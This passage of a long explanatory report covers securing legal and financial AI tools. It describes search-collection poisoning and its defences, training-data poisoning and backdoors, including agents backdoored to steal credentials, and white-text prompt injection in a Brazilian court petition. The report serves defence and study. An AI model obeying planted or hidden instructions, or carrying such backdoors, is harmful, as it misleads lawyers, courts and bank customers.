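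This only works if the deletion reaches every copy, including backups, the search index and any summaries. Permanent backups make that difficult. One solution is to encrypt each record with its own key. Destroying the key then makes all the copies unreadable at once. The keys need their own backups, and it must be possible to delete keys from them.

### Checking the copies that the AI reads

The protections so far apply to the official record, but the model works from extracted passages and summaries, so each derived copy needs a link back to the ruling it came from. The software that builds the index should store every passage with the hash of the source ruling, the passage's position in it, and the version of the extraction software. When the court publishes a new version of the ruling, the tool can find every passage with the old hash and rebuild it.

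A tool can check an extracted passage by comparing it word for word with the verified ruling at the recorded position. This takes a fraction of a second, so the tool can check each passage just before using it. Embeddings are harder to compare because the same text can produce slightly different numbers on different hardware. The checker has to either recompute a sample and allow a small tolerance, or periodically rebuild the whole index from verified rulings. Rebuilding takes more computation but also removes changes that nobody has noticed.

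There is no exact test for whether a summary is accurate. A hash can show that a summary hasn't changed since a lawyer approved it, but not that the lawyer was right to approve it. Having a language model summarise the ruling again and comparing the results proves little, because the model may choose different words. The safest practice is to use summaries only for finding rulings and to have the model answer from the verified text.

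A ruling's status, such as "overruled", needs the same protection as its text. A tool should look up that status in a signed source or the log each time it receives a question, since an older copy may miss a recent appeal. If a check fails, the tool should withhold the ruling, tell the user it has done so, and alert someone who can compare the ruling with an outside copy. It should also record which version of a ruling each answer used, because otherwise nobody can work out which decisions to reopen after discovering an alteration.

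These checks cover rulings that a court issued, so they can't help when a system searches other documents or a model invents a citation. Controlling what enters the search collection is therefore just as important.

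## Controlling which documents the system searches

An attacker who can't alter an official ruling may still be able to add a planted article or forged judgment to the documents a legal research tool searches. This can change the tool's answers even when every genuine ruling is intact. Researchers have shown many times that this attack, called collection poisoning, works, though almost always on general trivia rather than law or finance. Mistakes can have a similar effect. Judges have reproduced invented cases in real opinions, and legal databases have copied them.

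### How the search picks its passages

The search index holds an embedding, or list of numbers, for each passage, and the software creates one for each new question. It then scores every passage against the question, often by multiplying the corresponding numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. *UniC-RAG* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard design, in which only the few highest-scoring passages go to the language model.

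Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a question about tax on leased equipment has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). A ruling on that subject with the embedding (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. A child custody decision with the embedding (−0.6, 0.8) scores 0, so the search leaves it out.

The score measures whether a passage is on topic, not whether it is true. "The exemption covers leased equipment" and "The exemption does not cover leased equipment" usually get similar scores because they share a topic and use nearly the same words.

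### Five passages, three of them planted

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions that a planted document must meet: the search has to retrieve it, and it has to sway the answer. A false claim that ranks fortieth in the search results never reaches the model, while a passage that only repeats the question reaches the model but has little effect on the answer.

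Suppose a tax adviser asks whether an exemption covers leased equipment. The correct answer is no, but an attacker has published three articles with the opposite answer on a website that the tool copies. The scores below are invented.

| Rank | Passage | Source | Score | Exemption applies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planted article A | Outside website | 0.93 | Yes |
| 2 | Planted article B | Outside website | 0.91 | Yes |
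| 3 | Tribunal ruling | Court archive | 0.88 | No |
| 4 | Planted article C | Outside website | 0.87 | Yes |
| 5 | Later ruling that follows it | Court archive | 0.84 | No |
| 6 | Tax authority's guidance | Official website | 0.82 | No |
| 7 | Appeal judgment | Court archive | 0.80 | No |
| 8 | Ruling on a similar lease | Court archive | 0.77 | No |

If the tool fetches five passages, the model receives three that say yes and two that say no. The planted articles also push three genuine sources out of the top five, including the appeal judgment, which a lawyer would probably want to read first.

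A majority vote among the five passages gives the false answer, three to two. If the attacker had planted only article A, the correct answer would win four to one. Fetching eight passages also produces the correct answer here, five to three, but the attacker can respond by planting more articles. A rule that fills the five places from official sources before considering any others keeps out all three articles, however well they score.

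### PoisonedRAG and its successors

Much of this research builds on PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then uses a language model to write several texts that support that answer. In the simplest version, each text also contains the question, so the search system scores it highly. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual test set-up of five planted texts and five fetched passages per question, so the planted texts can fill every place and leave the model with no genuine evidence.

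Zou and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 97 percent, counting every output that contained the false answer, even if the output rejected it. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) repeated the attack with one planted text per question and used GPT-4 to judge whether the output endorsed the false answer. The success rate fell to 48.2 percent. It was 64.3 percent when measured by simple text matching, so about a third of the drop came from the stricter judging. The rest came from planting fewer texts and other changes to the test.

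Qian's own attack is harder to spot. It starts with a genuine passage that already ranks highly, rewords it so that it will keep its rank when text is added, and then adds a fluent sentence containing the false claim. This takes about 15 minutes of computing per document. The main test used Natural Questions, a set of general questions people typed into Google, and 361,000 Wikipedia passages. The planted text reached the top ten results for 84.6 percent of questions, and the model's response supported the false answer for 57.5 percent.

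Ten reviewers with experience in language research flagged only 14.7 percent of these texts as suspicious, compared with 56.7 percent of PoisonedRAG's texts and 7.3 percent of genuine passages. The rate of false answers fell to 41.5 percent with a larger collection of 21 million passages, and to an average of 39.3 percent when Qian designed the texts against one search model and tried them on others.

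PoisonedRAG needs new texts for every question. Geng and colleagues needed fewer because they grouped similar questions and wrote one text for each group. They planted 100 texts in collections of millions, attacked between 500 and 2,000 questions at once, and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. Rewording the questions, fetching more passages and using several more robust RAG designs did not stop the attack. However, the planted texts produce the same output for every question, such as a refusal to answer or a link to a malicious website, so the attack suits phishing or sabotage better than falsifying one point of tax law.

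Some systems search a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links, such as "case A overruled case B". In *RAG Safety*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) added a few false links to graphs of general knowledge. The search fetched at least one false link for over 90 percent of the attacked questions, though the models sometimes ignored it. A legal tool that stores the status of precedents in such a graph could be vulnerable to a very small edit.

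### Defences inside the search and the model

Qian tested three defences on the same trivia questions. A reranker is a second model that reads each passage together with the question and scores the passage again. Hybrid search combines embeddings with keyword matching. Passage isolation makes the language model answer separately from each passage, then takes a majority vote. The fourth column below is the third divided by the second, which estimates how often a planted text changes the answer once it has reached the model.

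| Defence | Planted text in top five | False answer endorsed | Success once fetched | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 57.5% | 75% | Normal |
| Reranker | 62.4% | 46.8% | 75% | 0.12 seconds more |
| Hybrid search and reranker | 54.7% | 41.5% | 76% | 0.12 seconds more |
| Isolation and vote | 76.8% | 38.2% | 50% | 5 times normal |
| All three | 54.7% | 25.6% | 47% | 6 times normal |

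Better searching keeps some planted texts away from the model, but about three-quarters of those that get through still change the answer. Voting doesn't keep planted texts out, but it reduces their effect on the answer. The two approaches work better together, although the attack still succeeds about a quarter of the time. An attacker who knows which reranker the defender uses can also design texts to get past it. When Qian tried this, the share of planted texts in the top ten rose from 73.2 to 79.4 percent, though it took 42 minutes per document.

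One planted text can win a vote among five passages, probably because the other passages often don't contain the answer. Pathmanathan and colleagues criticise voting defences for assuming that each genuine passage is enough to answer the question alone. That assumption fits law badly, because one judgment may state the rule while four others merely mention it. Counting votes is also the wrong method in law even without an attacker, since one supreme court decision should outweigh any number of lower court decisions.

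Pathmanathan and colleagues propose two defences that act before the language model receives anything. One, RAGPart, cuts each document into fragments, embeds them separately and averages the embeddings in different combinations. It then keeps the documents that appear most often across the resulting searches. Suppose it averages three fragments at a time from a document with five, two of which an attacker has tampered with. Nine of the ten possible combinations include at least one bad fragment, but only three include both. If averaging dilutes a single bad fragment enough to make it harmless, as the researchers assume, the attacker controls only three of the ten searches, too few for the tampered document to be kept.

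RAGMask hides short stretches of a document one at a time, rescoring it each time. If hiding a few words makes the score drop sharply, those words were probably put there to make the search select the document, so the software removes them and ranks the document again.

The researchers tested both methods on Natural Questions and on FiQA, a collection of about 58,000 financial documents. Theirs is the only one of these attack and defence studies to use financial text, and none used legal text. Both methods made the search fetch planted documents less often in all four attacks, but the tests didn't measure whether the final answers improved. Neither method can stop a plain false statement that closely resembles the question, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and most forged legal commentary would probably take this form.

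Another approach traces an answer back to the words that produced it. Chen and colleagues' method, TRACE, calculates which words in the fetched passages most influence the model's answer. It raises an alarm if the same influential words recur across several passages, as they tend to when someone has planted five texts with the same message. In a balanced setting on general trivia, it caught 88 percent of attacks with a false-positive rate of 13 percent. It took one to nine seconds per question, compared with five to seventeen for RAGForensics, an older method that has a language model inspect the passages.

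TRACE can also raise a false alarm when genuine documents agree. Chen and colleagues built 17 sets in which at least three genuine passages supported the right answer, and the false-positive rate rose to 39 percent. Courts follow precedent, so a good legal search often returns several rulings that make the same point in the same words. TRACE would probably raise many false alarms on such results, and it could easily miss an attacker who plants a single document. It also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which companies that sell models over the internet don't usually provide.

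### Whether the model notices false law

A model with enough legal knowledge might reject a false passage without any of these defences. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *J&H*. They gave five models the facts of Chinese criminal cases and asked them to pick the right crime from four similar ones. Some versions included the statute for the correct crime, and others the statute for one of the wrong crimes, with a note that the model could refer to it.

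The correct statute raised the accuracy of LLaMA3, a general model from Meta, from 67.9 to 83.4 percent. The wrong statute lowered it to 47.1 percent. The accuracy of Farui, a Chinese model built for law, fell only from 84.9 to 82.4 percent with the wrong statute. It fell much further, to 55.5 percent in the worse of two versions, when one added sentence said that a legal professional thought the defendant had committed a different crime. Even a school pupil's opinion cut LLaMA3's accuracy to 42.3 percent.

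Telling the models to reason step by step through the elements of the crime didn't reliably help. These are old models, so the exact figures are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. The problem remains, though, because a legal research tool is supposed to follow the law it fetches rather than the model's memory, which may be out of date. Making a model rely more on the statutes it fetches can also make it more likely to follow bad ones. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that the models that reasoned best over knowledge graphs were also easier to mislead with false links.

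Newer models do better when the false claim is in the question. In *IslamicLegalBench*, Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues (2026) asked nine models 51 questions with false premises about Islamic law. One question said that the jurist Abu Hanifa required a contract for advance payment to state eight conditions, but the correct number is six. Llama 4 Maverick, another Meta model, accepted the premise and listed eight. Overall, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each challenged 92 percent of the false premises, while GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, accepted 86 percent.

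The 92 percent figure is encouraging but covers a narrow kind of error. In 45 of the 51 questions, the false premise concerned the author, school or century of a well-known book, and the other six dealt with the conditions in a ruling. The models answered without a search collection, so no fetched document supported the false claim. A model can correct a mistake about a famous medieval text if it learned the facts in training, but it has no such knowledge of an opinion that a bank's Shariah board issued last month. Qian's results are consistent with this. In about 18 percent of the failed attacks, the model kept to what it already knew, typically for well-established facts such as the speed of light.

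### Invented cases in real databases

Legal research tools make mistakes even when nobody attacks them. Magesh and colleagues (2025), whose results Elmahjub and colleagues summarise, found that Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of test questions accurately and gave false or unsupported answers to 17 percent. Westlaw's AI research tool answered 42 percent accurately and gave false or unsupported answers to 33 percent. Both tools' remaining answers were incomplete. GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, gave false or unsupported answers to 43 percent. The companies have changed their products since then, so these rates are probably out of date. When ordinary errors are this common, a user who finds one bad answer has little reason to suspect a planted document.

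Some invented cases have entered legal databases. In the best-documented example, a federal judge in New York sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* on 22 June 2023 for citing cases that did not exist. The judge attached a copy of one of them, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", and watermarked it with an instruction not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both copied the full text of the fake case and turned its citations into links, which led to other fake cases. Both replaced the text with an image within a few days.

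The publishers of Lexis and Westlaw now place a notice above any decision that discusses citations of this kind and leave the citations unlinked. On 5 June 2026, UNC Law Library counted 889 decisions with such a notice on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw. At about the same time, the legal scholar Damien Charlotin's public database listed 1,058 US cases. Some of the difference may be decisions the publishers don't carry, but some may be decisions they carry without a notice.

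A notice at the top of the page warns people who read a decision from the start, but search software splits the decision into passages, so a fake citation on page twelve may reach the model without the notice. A tool that copies these decisions should attach the notice to every passage or leave out the passages that contain fake citations.

Charlotin's total grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had reached 2,184, with 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. A separate UK list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases that month (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

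These totals mostly count mistakes that someone caught. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes cases where generative AI produced false material, usually fake citations, and leaves out fake citations from other causes. Nobody knows how many invented citations judges have relied on without noticing, which is the number that matters most for a search collection. Pfefferkorn warns in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that invented cases could end up in judicial opinions, and UNC Law Library says that at least one judge has cited fake authority. The fake Varghese case has spread very little, however. Only one other court had cited it by June 2026, and it did so to warn lawyers about invented cases.

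### Six controls, in order

The first control is to restrict who can add or change documents. Neither the staff who use the research tool nor the language model needs permission to edit the collection. Software that copies from websites should be limited to a fixed list of sites. The attack studies all assume that the attacker can add a document, so they don't measure how much these restrictions help, but an attacker who can't add or change documents can't poison the collection. The restrictions don't stop a dishonest employee who has edit access, a false page on a permitted site, or a genuine court opinion that cites an invented case.

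Next, the operator should give each source a trust level. A court's own archive might be level one, official guidance level two, commercial publishers level three and everything else level four. A bank could rank a regulator's filing system above company press releases, and those above investment blogs. Ordinary software should assign the level based on where it obtained the document, because an attacker can write "official judgment" in the text. The search then uses similarity scores only to rank documents within a level. This would have kept out all three planted articles in the tax example. Trust levels offer no protection if the official source is wrong or someone has broken into it, and they can hide a good article that explains why a ruling no longer applies.

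Before a document enters the collection, software can check that it is authentic. For a judgment, it can look up the case number, court and date in the court's register and compare the text with the official copy, using a hash or signature where the court provides one. This is more useful than looking for odd writing. Many filters reject text with high perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. But in tests by Pathmanathan and colleagues, planted passages that a language model had rewritten had lower perplexity than ordinary ones, averaging 74 on trivia and 53 on financial text, compared with 143 for ordinary passages. A similar filter caught only 8.7 percent of Qian's planted texts. Checking the register works well for judgments, but it can't verify commentary, which has no register, or catch a mistake in a real judgment.

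Once the model has written an answer, ordinary software should compare every quotation word for word with the official text. *Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering service for Islamic topics that checks quotations from the Qur'an this way. When a user requests a verse, the service fetches it from a fixed source and returns it unchanged. Rulings are somewhat harder to check, because a court may have issued corrected versions and the software has to identify which one applies. An exact quotation can also mislead. A judgment often sets out the losing side's argument before rejecting it, and a tool that quotes that argument as the court's view will still pass the check.

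Software should also look up each citation in a citator, a service that lists the later decisions that cite a case and shows whether a court has overruled it. The main US examples are Shepard's on Lexis and KeyCite on Westlaw. The check must compare the case name, court and year as well as the volume and page number, because an invented case may carry a real case's citation, and both publishers have occasionally linked such a case to the real one. Citators also differ in coverage. In June 2026, Shepard's listed 289 citations to *Mata v. Avianca*, while KeyCite listed 265. A person should therefore check any case with a missing entry, since it may still be real. Someone also has to read the ruling, because a citator can't catch a real case cited for something it didn't decide.

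The last control is the ability to remove everything that came from one source. Each passage needs a label that records its source, who added it and when. If a reviewer discovers that planted article A is false, the operator can delete everything from the same website, including B and C, even if no one has recognised them as false. The deletion must also cover stored summaries and any notes an agent has saved from earlier answers. If the attacker had spread the three articles across three websites, deleting by source would remove only A.

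## Checking training data and models from outside

Deleting a false example from training data doesn't undo its effect on a model already trained on it, whereas deleting a planted article from a search collection keeps it out of every later answer. The usual remedy is to retrain the model without the false example, which requires knowing which example was false. A law firm or bank that buys its model from another company usually has neither the data nor the means to retrain it.

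### What poisoned examples do to a model

During training, software gives the model an example, compares the model's output with the recorded answer, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to shrink the difference. A false example moves the parameters in the wrong direction. If the training data contains many similar true examples, their adjustments mostly cancel this error, but if it contains few, the error remains.

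In pretraining, a language model learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can feasibly poison this text through public comment areas, without needing their own website. In fine-tuning, a developer trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, such as contracts that lawyers have marked up. In routine retraining, a bank updates a credit or fraud model with its latest cases.

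Poisoning can cause a general loss of accuracy, a targeted error or a backdoor. A general loss is the easiest to notice. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, describes an experiment that flipped 5 percent of the labels in an insurance fraud dataset. *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) reports that the model then caught 47 percent of fraudulent claims, down from 88 percent, and that its overall accuracy fell from 97.2 to 74.5 percent. Any routine test would catch a drop that large.

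Targeted errors affect a chosen person or group and leave everyone else's results unchanged. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) trained a small model on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They picked narrow groups by education, race and gender, and for each group added as many falsely labelled records as it had members. In the ten groups affected most, the error rate rose by an average of 15 percentage points, and in the worst it rose by 47. The rise in a typical group would have been smaller.

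A backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who tests every group, and it doesn't require a language model. *CatBack* (2025) planted backdoors in XGBoost, a widely used model for tables of data. With 1 percent of the training data poisoned, the trigger worked about 99 percent of the time, while accuracy on ordinary records stayed around 85 percent.

### The 250-document study

In October 2025, the AI developer Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiment on pretraining poisoning up to that time. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, including all those with 7 or 13 billion parameters, trained on about 20 tokens (words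 or parts of words) per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest size. The rest were smaller models that trained on half or twice as many tokens per parameter.

The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared, and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 of these documents. A hundred were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The 250 documents totaled about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016 percent of the largest's.

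Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly and colleagues suggest that although a larger model trains on more clean text, which could dilute the poison, it offsets this by learning more from each example. The poison also likely persists because clean text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so it does little to correct what the model has learned about that phrase.

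The same pattern held in other tests. Halving or doubling the clean data for the two smaller model sizes made little difference. In another experiment, a trigger made an existing model switch from English to German. The attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even though their share of the data varied from 0.1 to 5 percent. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely weakened the attack.

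Making a model produce gibberish is much easier than biasing a legal or credit decision, because a biased answer has to be fluent, plausible and wrong in a particular direction. The study didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Extra clean training did slowly weaken the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic says attackers mainly struggle to get their pages into the training data. An attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer.

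### Harder goals

Newer experiments suggest how many poisoned examples an attacker needs depends heavily on the attacker's goal. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that type commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command, and they counted a success if any of 32 attempts at a prompt worked.

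With 0.1 percent of the pretraining text poisoned, a rare string of characters triggered the command on 10.5 percent of prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as in the gibberish study, it worked on only 1.4 percent, though that result comes from a single training run. When the trigger was instead an ordinary file path containing a company's name, the attack at the 0.1 percent rate succeeded on 92.7 percent of prompts with the largest model and 13.1 percent with the smallest. An attacker using this kind of trigger doesn't need to plant anything after training, because the victim supplies the trigger. A party's name in a contract might work the same way, though the researchers tested only file paths.

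In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned agents to steal a user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. In 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples and usually did with about 1,000 or more. Adding more clean data didn't prevent the backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) even reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect.

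Biasing a model's advice may take much less poisoned data. In *AutoBackdoor* (2025), an attack on a model's recommendations succeeded 61 percent of the time after fine-tuning with 10 poisoned examples, and 96 percent with 200. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, found it easier to make a model negative about a topic than positive. If that holds in finance, an attacker could more easily make an AI adviser disparage a rival's shares than promote the attacker's.

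Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) describe the closest parallel to fraud work in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*. They fine-tuned two small language models to review security alerts, and the poisoned versions consistently dismissed genuine alerts about one user. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its investigators' past decisions could have the same problem. None of these experiments planted a bias about a point of law or a borrower, so the number of examples needed for either is still unknown.

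### How false labels reach fraud and credit models

A fraud model learns from payments labelled "fraud" or "legitimate", and many of those labels depend on people with a stake in the outcome. The bank investigates a payment if the customer disputes it, and usually counts it as legitimate if nobody complains for a few months. A fraudster who opened the account under an invented name will never complain. Staff can also close a real alert as a false alarm, and a loan officer can extend a failing loan so that it doesn't count as a default.

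Retraining can give these labels a lot of influence because the newest data may affect the model disproportionately, according to *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023). It also describes obstacles for the attacker, who has a limited supply of stolen cards and can't easily tell what the model has learned while investigators are still reviewing payments. Insiders face fewer obstacles. *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (2024), an insurance case study, argues that altering a single branch's data could be enough, and that an attacker can add a backdoor during a model update. Simple cleaning, such as removing duplicate records, can hinder such attacks.

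Errors can also compound as a model is retrained. Once it starts missing a certain kind of fraud, fewer investigators look at that fraud, and more of it enters the next round of training as legitimate. Zeng and colleagues describe a simulation by Zhan and colleagues in which an attacker added a few bad examples in each round. The error rate was 0.21 percent after five rounds, 0.73 percent after ten and 30 percent after fifteen. The simulation used artificial data with only two variables, so a real model might behave quite differently, but it shows why small monthly changes can be misleading.

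### A worked example

In an invented example, a bank trains its fraud model on one million payments, of which 10,000 are fraudulent. The payments include 2,000 gift card purchases from accounts less than a month old, and 400 of those are fraudulent. An attacker gets 300 of the 400 labelled "legitimate", which corrupts 0.03 percent of all the labels.

The apparent fraud rate in the group falls from 20 percent to 5 percent, so the retrained model treats new gift card purchases as fairly safe. The other 998,000 payments have the same labels as before, so the model's behaviour on them hardly changes. The next month has the same mix of payments. Before the attack, the model would have made 7,000 errors on them: 2,000 missed frauds and 5,000 false alarms. In the group, it now misses 320 frauds instead of 80 but raises 40 false alarms instead of 160, so the total rises by only 120 errors in a million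 payments.

The last column assumes that the attacker gets the same share of the new month's labels changed, and that all the frauds the model still catches are correctly labeled.

| Measure | Before the attack | After, with true labels | After, with the bank's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 99.30% | 99.29% | 99.32% |
| Share of all fraud caught | 80.0% | 77.6% | 80.0% |
| Share of the group's fraud caught | 80% | 20% | 80% |
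| Frauds missed in the group | 80 | 320 | 20 |

Overall accuracy hardly changes because the group makes up just 0.2 percent of payments. Testing the group separately would reveal the problem, but only with correct labels. If the bank used its own labels, the model would appear to have improved slightly.

### Checks on the training data

A bank should record where each label came from, who set it, when, and on what evidence. If one reviewer cleared most of the 300 payments, the records make that easy to find. But they can't show that any single label is false, and if an authorised employee enters a false label, its record will still be valid.

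Limiting the influence of any one source makes the attack harder. If no reviewer or branch may supply more than 50 labels in a narrow group, the attacker in the example needs six sources. A cap on each source's share of the whole dataset would be almost useless, because 300 labels are a tiny fraction of it. Attackers can still spread their labels over many accounts, and a strict cap discards good data from a branch that sees most cases of a certain fraud.

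The bank can also keep a model trained on older, trusted data, run it beside the new one, and compare how many payments each flags in every group. This comparison needs no labels. In the example, the old model would flag 480 of the group's payments and the new one only 120. The old model has to stay fixed, because comparing each month's model with the previous month's would miss a slow attack. But customers and criminals also change their habits, and *AI Product Security* (2023), a guide for developers, warns that checks for shifting data may not distinguish natural change from poisoning, so a person has to find out why the models disagree.

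Investigators can look for false labels by rechecking the groups where the two models differ most. In the example, 300 of the 1,900 "legitimate" labels in the group are false, so rechecking 20 at random has about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one, compared with 0.6 percent for 20 from the whole dataset. The bank still has to choose the right groups, and there are far more possible combinations of features than it can test.

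Automatic filters are a weaker protection. Jagielski and colleagues tested several that look for unusual training examples, but these had limited success because the poisoned records resembled ordinary ones. Filtering for quality can even increase the share of poisoned data. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) mixed 100 specially designed poisoned examples with 1,900 clean ones, then kept only those that scored best. Even when the filter discarded 90 percent of the data, more than 90 of the 100 poisoned examples survived, raising their share from 5 percent to over 45 percent.

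### Checks on a model that someone else trained

Benchmark scores, which buyers often use to choose models, do not help detect poisoning. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks, while the clean one averaged 58.3 percent.

A signed model file lets the buyer confirm that nobody has replaced or altered the model since the publisher released it. As with a signed ruling, the signature doesn't show that the content is sound. In SilentCall, the attacker is the publisher, so its signature would be valid. Signatures are still worth checking, but the buyer also needs to know how the publisher trained the model.

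A contract can require the vendor to disclose the original model, the sources of the fine-tuning data, the tests it has run and every later update. If the model runs on the vendor's own servers, the buyer should also ask for a fixed version, so that the model doesn't change without warning. A dishonest vendor can omit any of this information, and even an honest one may not know much about the pretraining data, especially if it started from another company's model, though it can describe its fine-tuning data quite precisely.

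A buyer that has the model file can look for a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues detected their own backdoor by raising the model's temperature, which makes its output more random. The hidden behaviour then sometimes appeared without the trigger. The tester still has to recognise that behaviour, and a stolen password is easier to recognise than slightly biased advice. An attacker can also train the model further so that the behaviour appears less often without the trigger. A second method is to compare the model's parameters with those of a clean model trained in the same way. A model-sharing site could do this, but most buyers couldn't. If the buyer has reason to distrust the publisher, a clean result is therefore weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

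Removing a suspected backdoor has drawbacks. Das and colleagues tested two approaches, and both could suppress the biases, but they either made the model much less useful or required a lot of extra computing. Going back to an earlier version is often simpler, but the bank needs to have kept the old model, its training data and the software that prepared its inputs, and to know when the poisoning began. An old fraud model will also miss newer kinds of fraud, so it should be a stopgap while the bank corrects the labels and retrains. For agents, limits on what the model may do are a useful second defence, because they don't depend on finding the backdoor.

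### Models that banks train together

Criminals move money between banks, so a model trained on data from several banks can detect patterns that no single bank would see. Privacy and bank secrecy laws often prevent banks from pooling customer records. In federated learning, each bank trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the parameter changes to a central server. The server combines the changes and returns the updated model to all the banks.

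Because the server never receives the records, it can't check the labels. A dishonest bank, or a dishonest employee at any bank, can therefore affect every other member's model. Suppose nine banks propose raising a parameter by 0.1 and a tenth proposes lowering it by 5. A plain average lowers it by 0.41. If the server discards the highest and lowest proposals before averaging, the parameter rises by 0.1, as the nine banks proposed.

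An attacker can avoid having its updates discarded as outliers by staying within the normal range. If honest proposals vary between 0.05 and 0.15, a bank that always submits 0.06 will look ordinary and still shift the model in the direction it wants every round. Discarding outliers can also remove useful updates from honest members, because the first bank to encounter a new scam may have a good reason to send an unusual update.

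*DPFedBank* (2024), a proposed design for financial institutions, has the server check each bank's updates with cryptographic proofs and anomaly-detection software. A proof can show that a bank followed the agreed procedure, but a bank can follow that procedure and still use false labels. Some designs also hide each bank's update from the server because updates can reveal customer information, which makes malicious updates harder to spot. *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) presents a system designed for both malicious banks and a server that tries to infer private data, but its guarantees hold only if the number of malicious banks in each group stays within a limit.

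Banks that train a fraud-detection model together should each treat it like one from an outside vendor. Before using a new version, a bank can test it on cases that its own investigators have confirmed, and compare the results group by group with those of a model trained only on the bank's own data. The bank joined the project to catch kinds of fraud it has never seen, and these tests won't reveal the shared model's errors on those.

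## Screening court filings and client documents for hidden instructions

A single document can mislead a model even if the model was trained on clean data. A litigant or borrower can format a sentence so that people don't see it but software still passes it to the model. Between May and November 2026, courts in Brazil and the United States reported dozens of filings with such sentences.

### How hidden words reach the model

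A PDF stores the characters on a page together with their font, size, colour and position. A PDF viewer uses all of this to draw the page, so white letters on a white background are invisible. Software that prepares documents for a language model usually extracts only the characters. In *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, Sagin suggests copying everything on a page and pasting it into a plain text editor, where any white or tiny text appears along with the rest. Text can also be hidden under an image, beyond the edge of the page or in the file's metadata, such as its list of keywords.

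Optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of a page into text, mostly avoids the problem because it works from what is visible. But systems rarely use it on files that already contain text, since direct extraction is faster and makes fewer mistakes.

The court's system then joins the extracted text to its own instructions, and the model can't reliably tell the two apart. Because developers train language models to follow instructions, the model may obey the hidden sentence. Sagin, who chairs the AI committee of the Mato Grosso bar, says advanced models increasingly resist simple injections but none is immune. He recommends telling the model at the start to treat the document only as material to analyse. This probably helps, but the warning is only more text, so the model may not follow it.

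### Two fines in the labour courts

On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, issued what Sagin calls the first public penalty for prompt injection in a court filing. A worker had sued over unregistered employment. His lawyers' petition contained a sentence in white text telling any AI to contest the petition superficially and not to challenge its documents, regardless of any other command. Judges don't contest petitions, so the sentence would have been most useful if the employer's lawyer had used AI to write the defence.

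Galileu, the labour courts' drafting tool, flagged the passage and kept it out of its own processing, according to a court statement reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026). The judge then examined the text himself. The court that issued the statement built Galileu and has an interest in its reputation, but there is no sign that any AI output changed. The employer never filed a defence for the command to weaken.

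The judge fined the two lawyers 10 percent of the claim's value, about R$84,250, or 52 times Brazil's monthly minimum wage, and reported them to the bar. Tavares (2026) reported in *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA* that the lawyers publicly disputed the fine and said they had meant to protect their client from AI.

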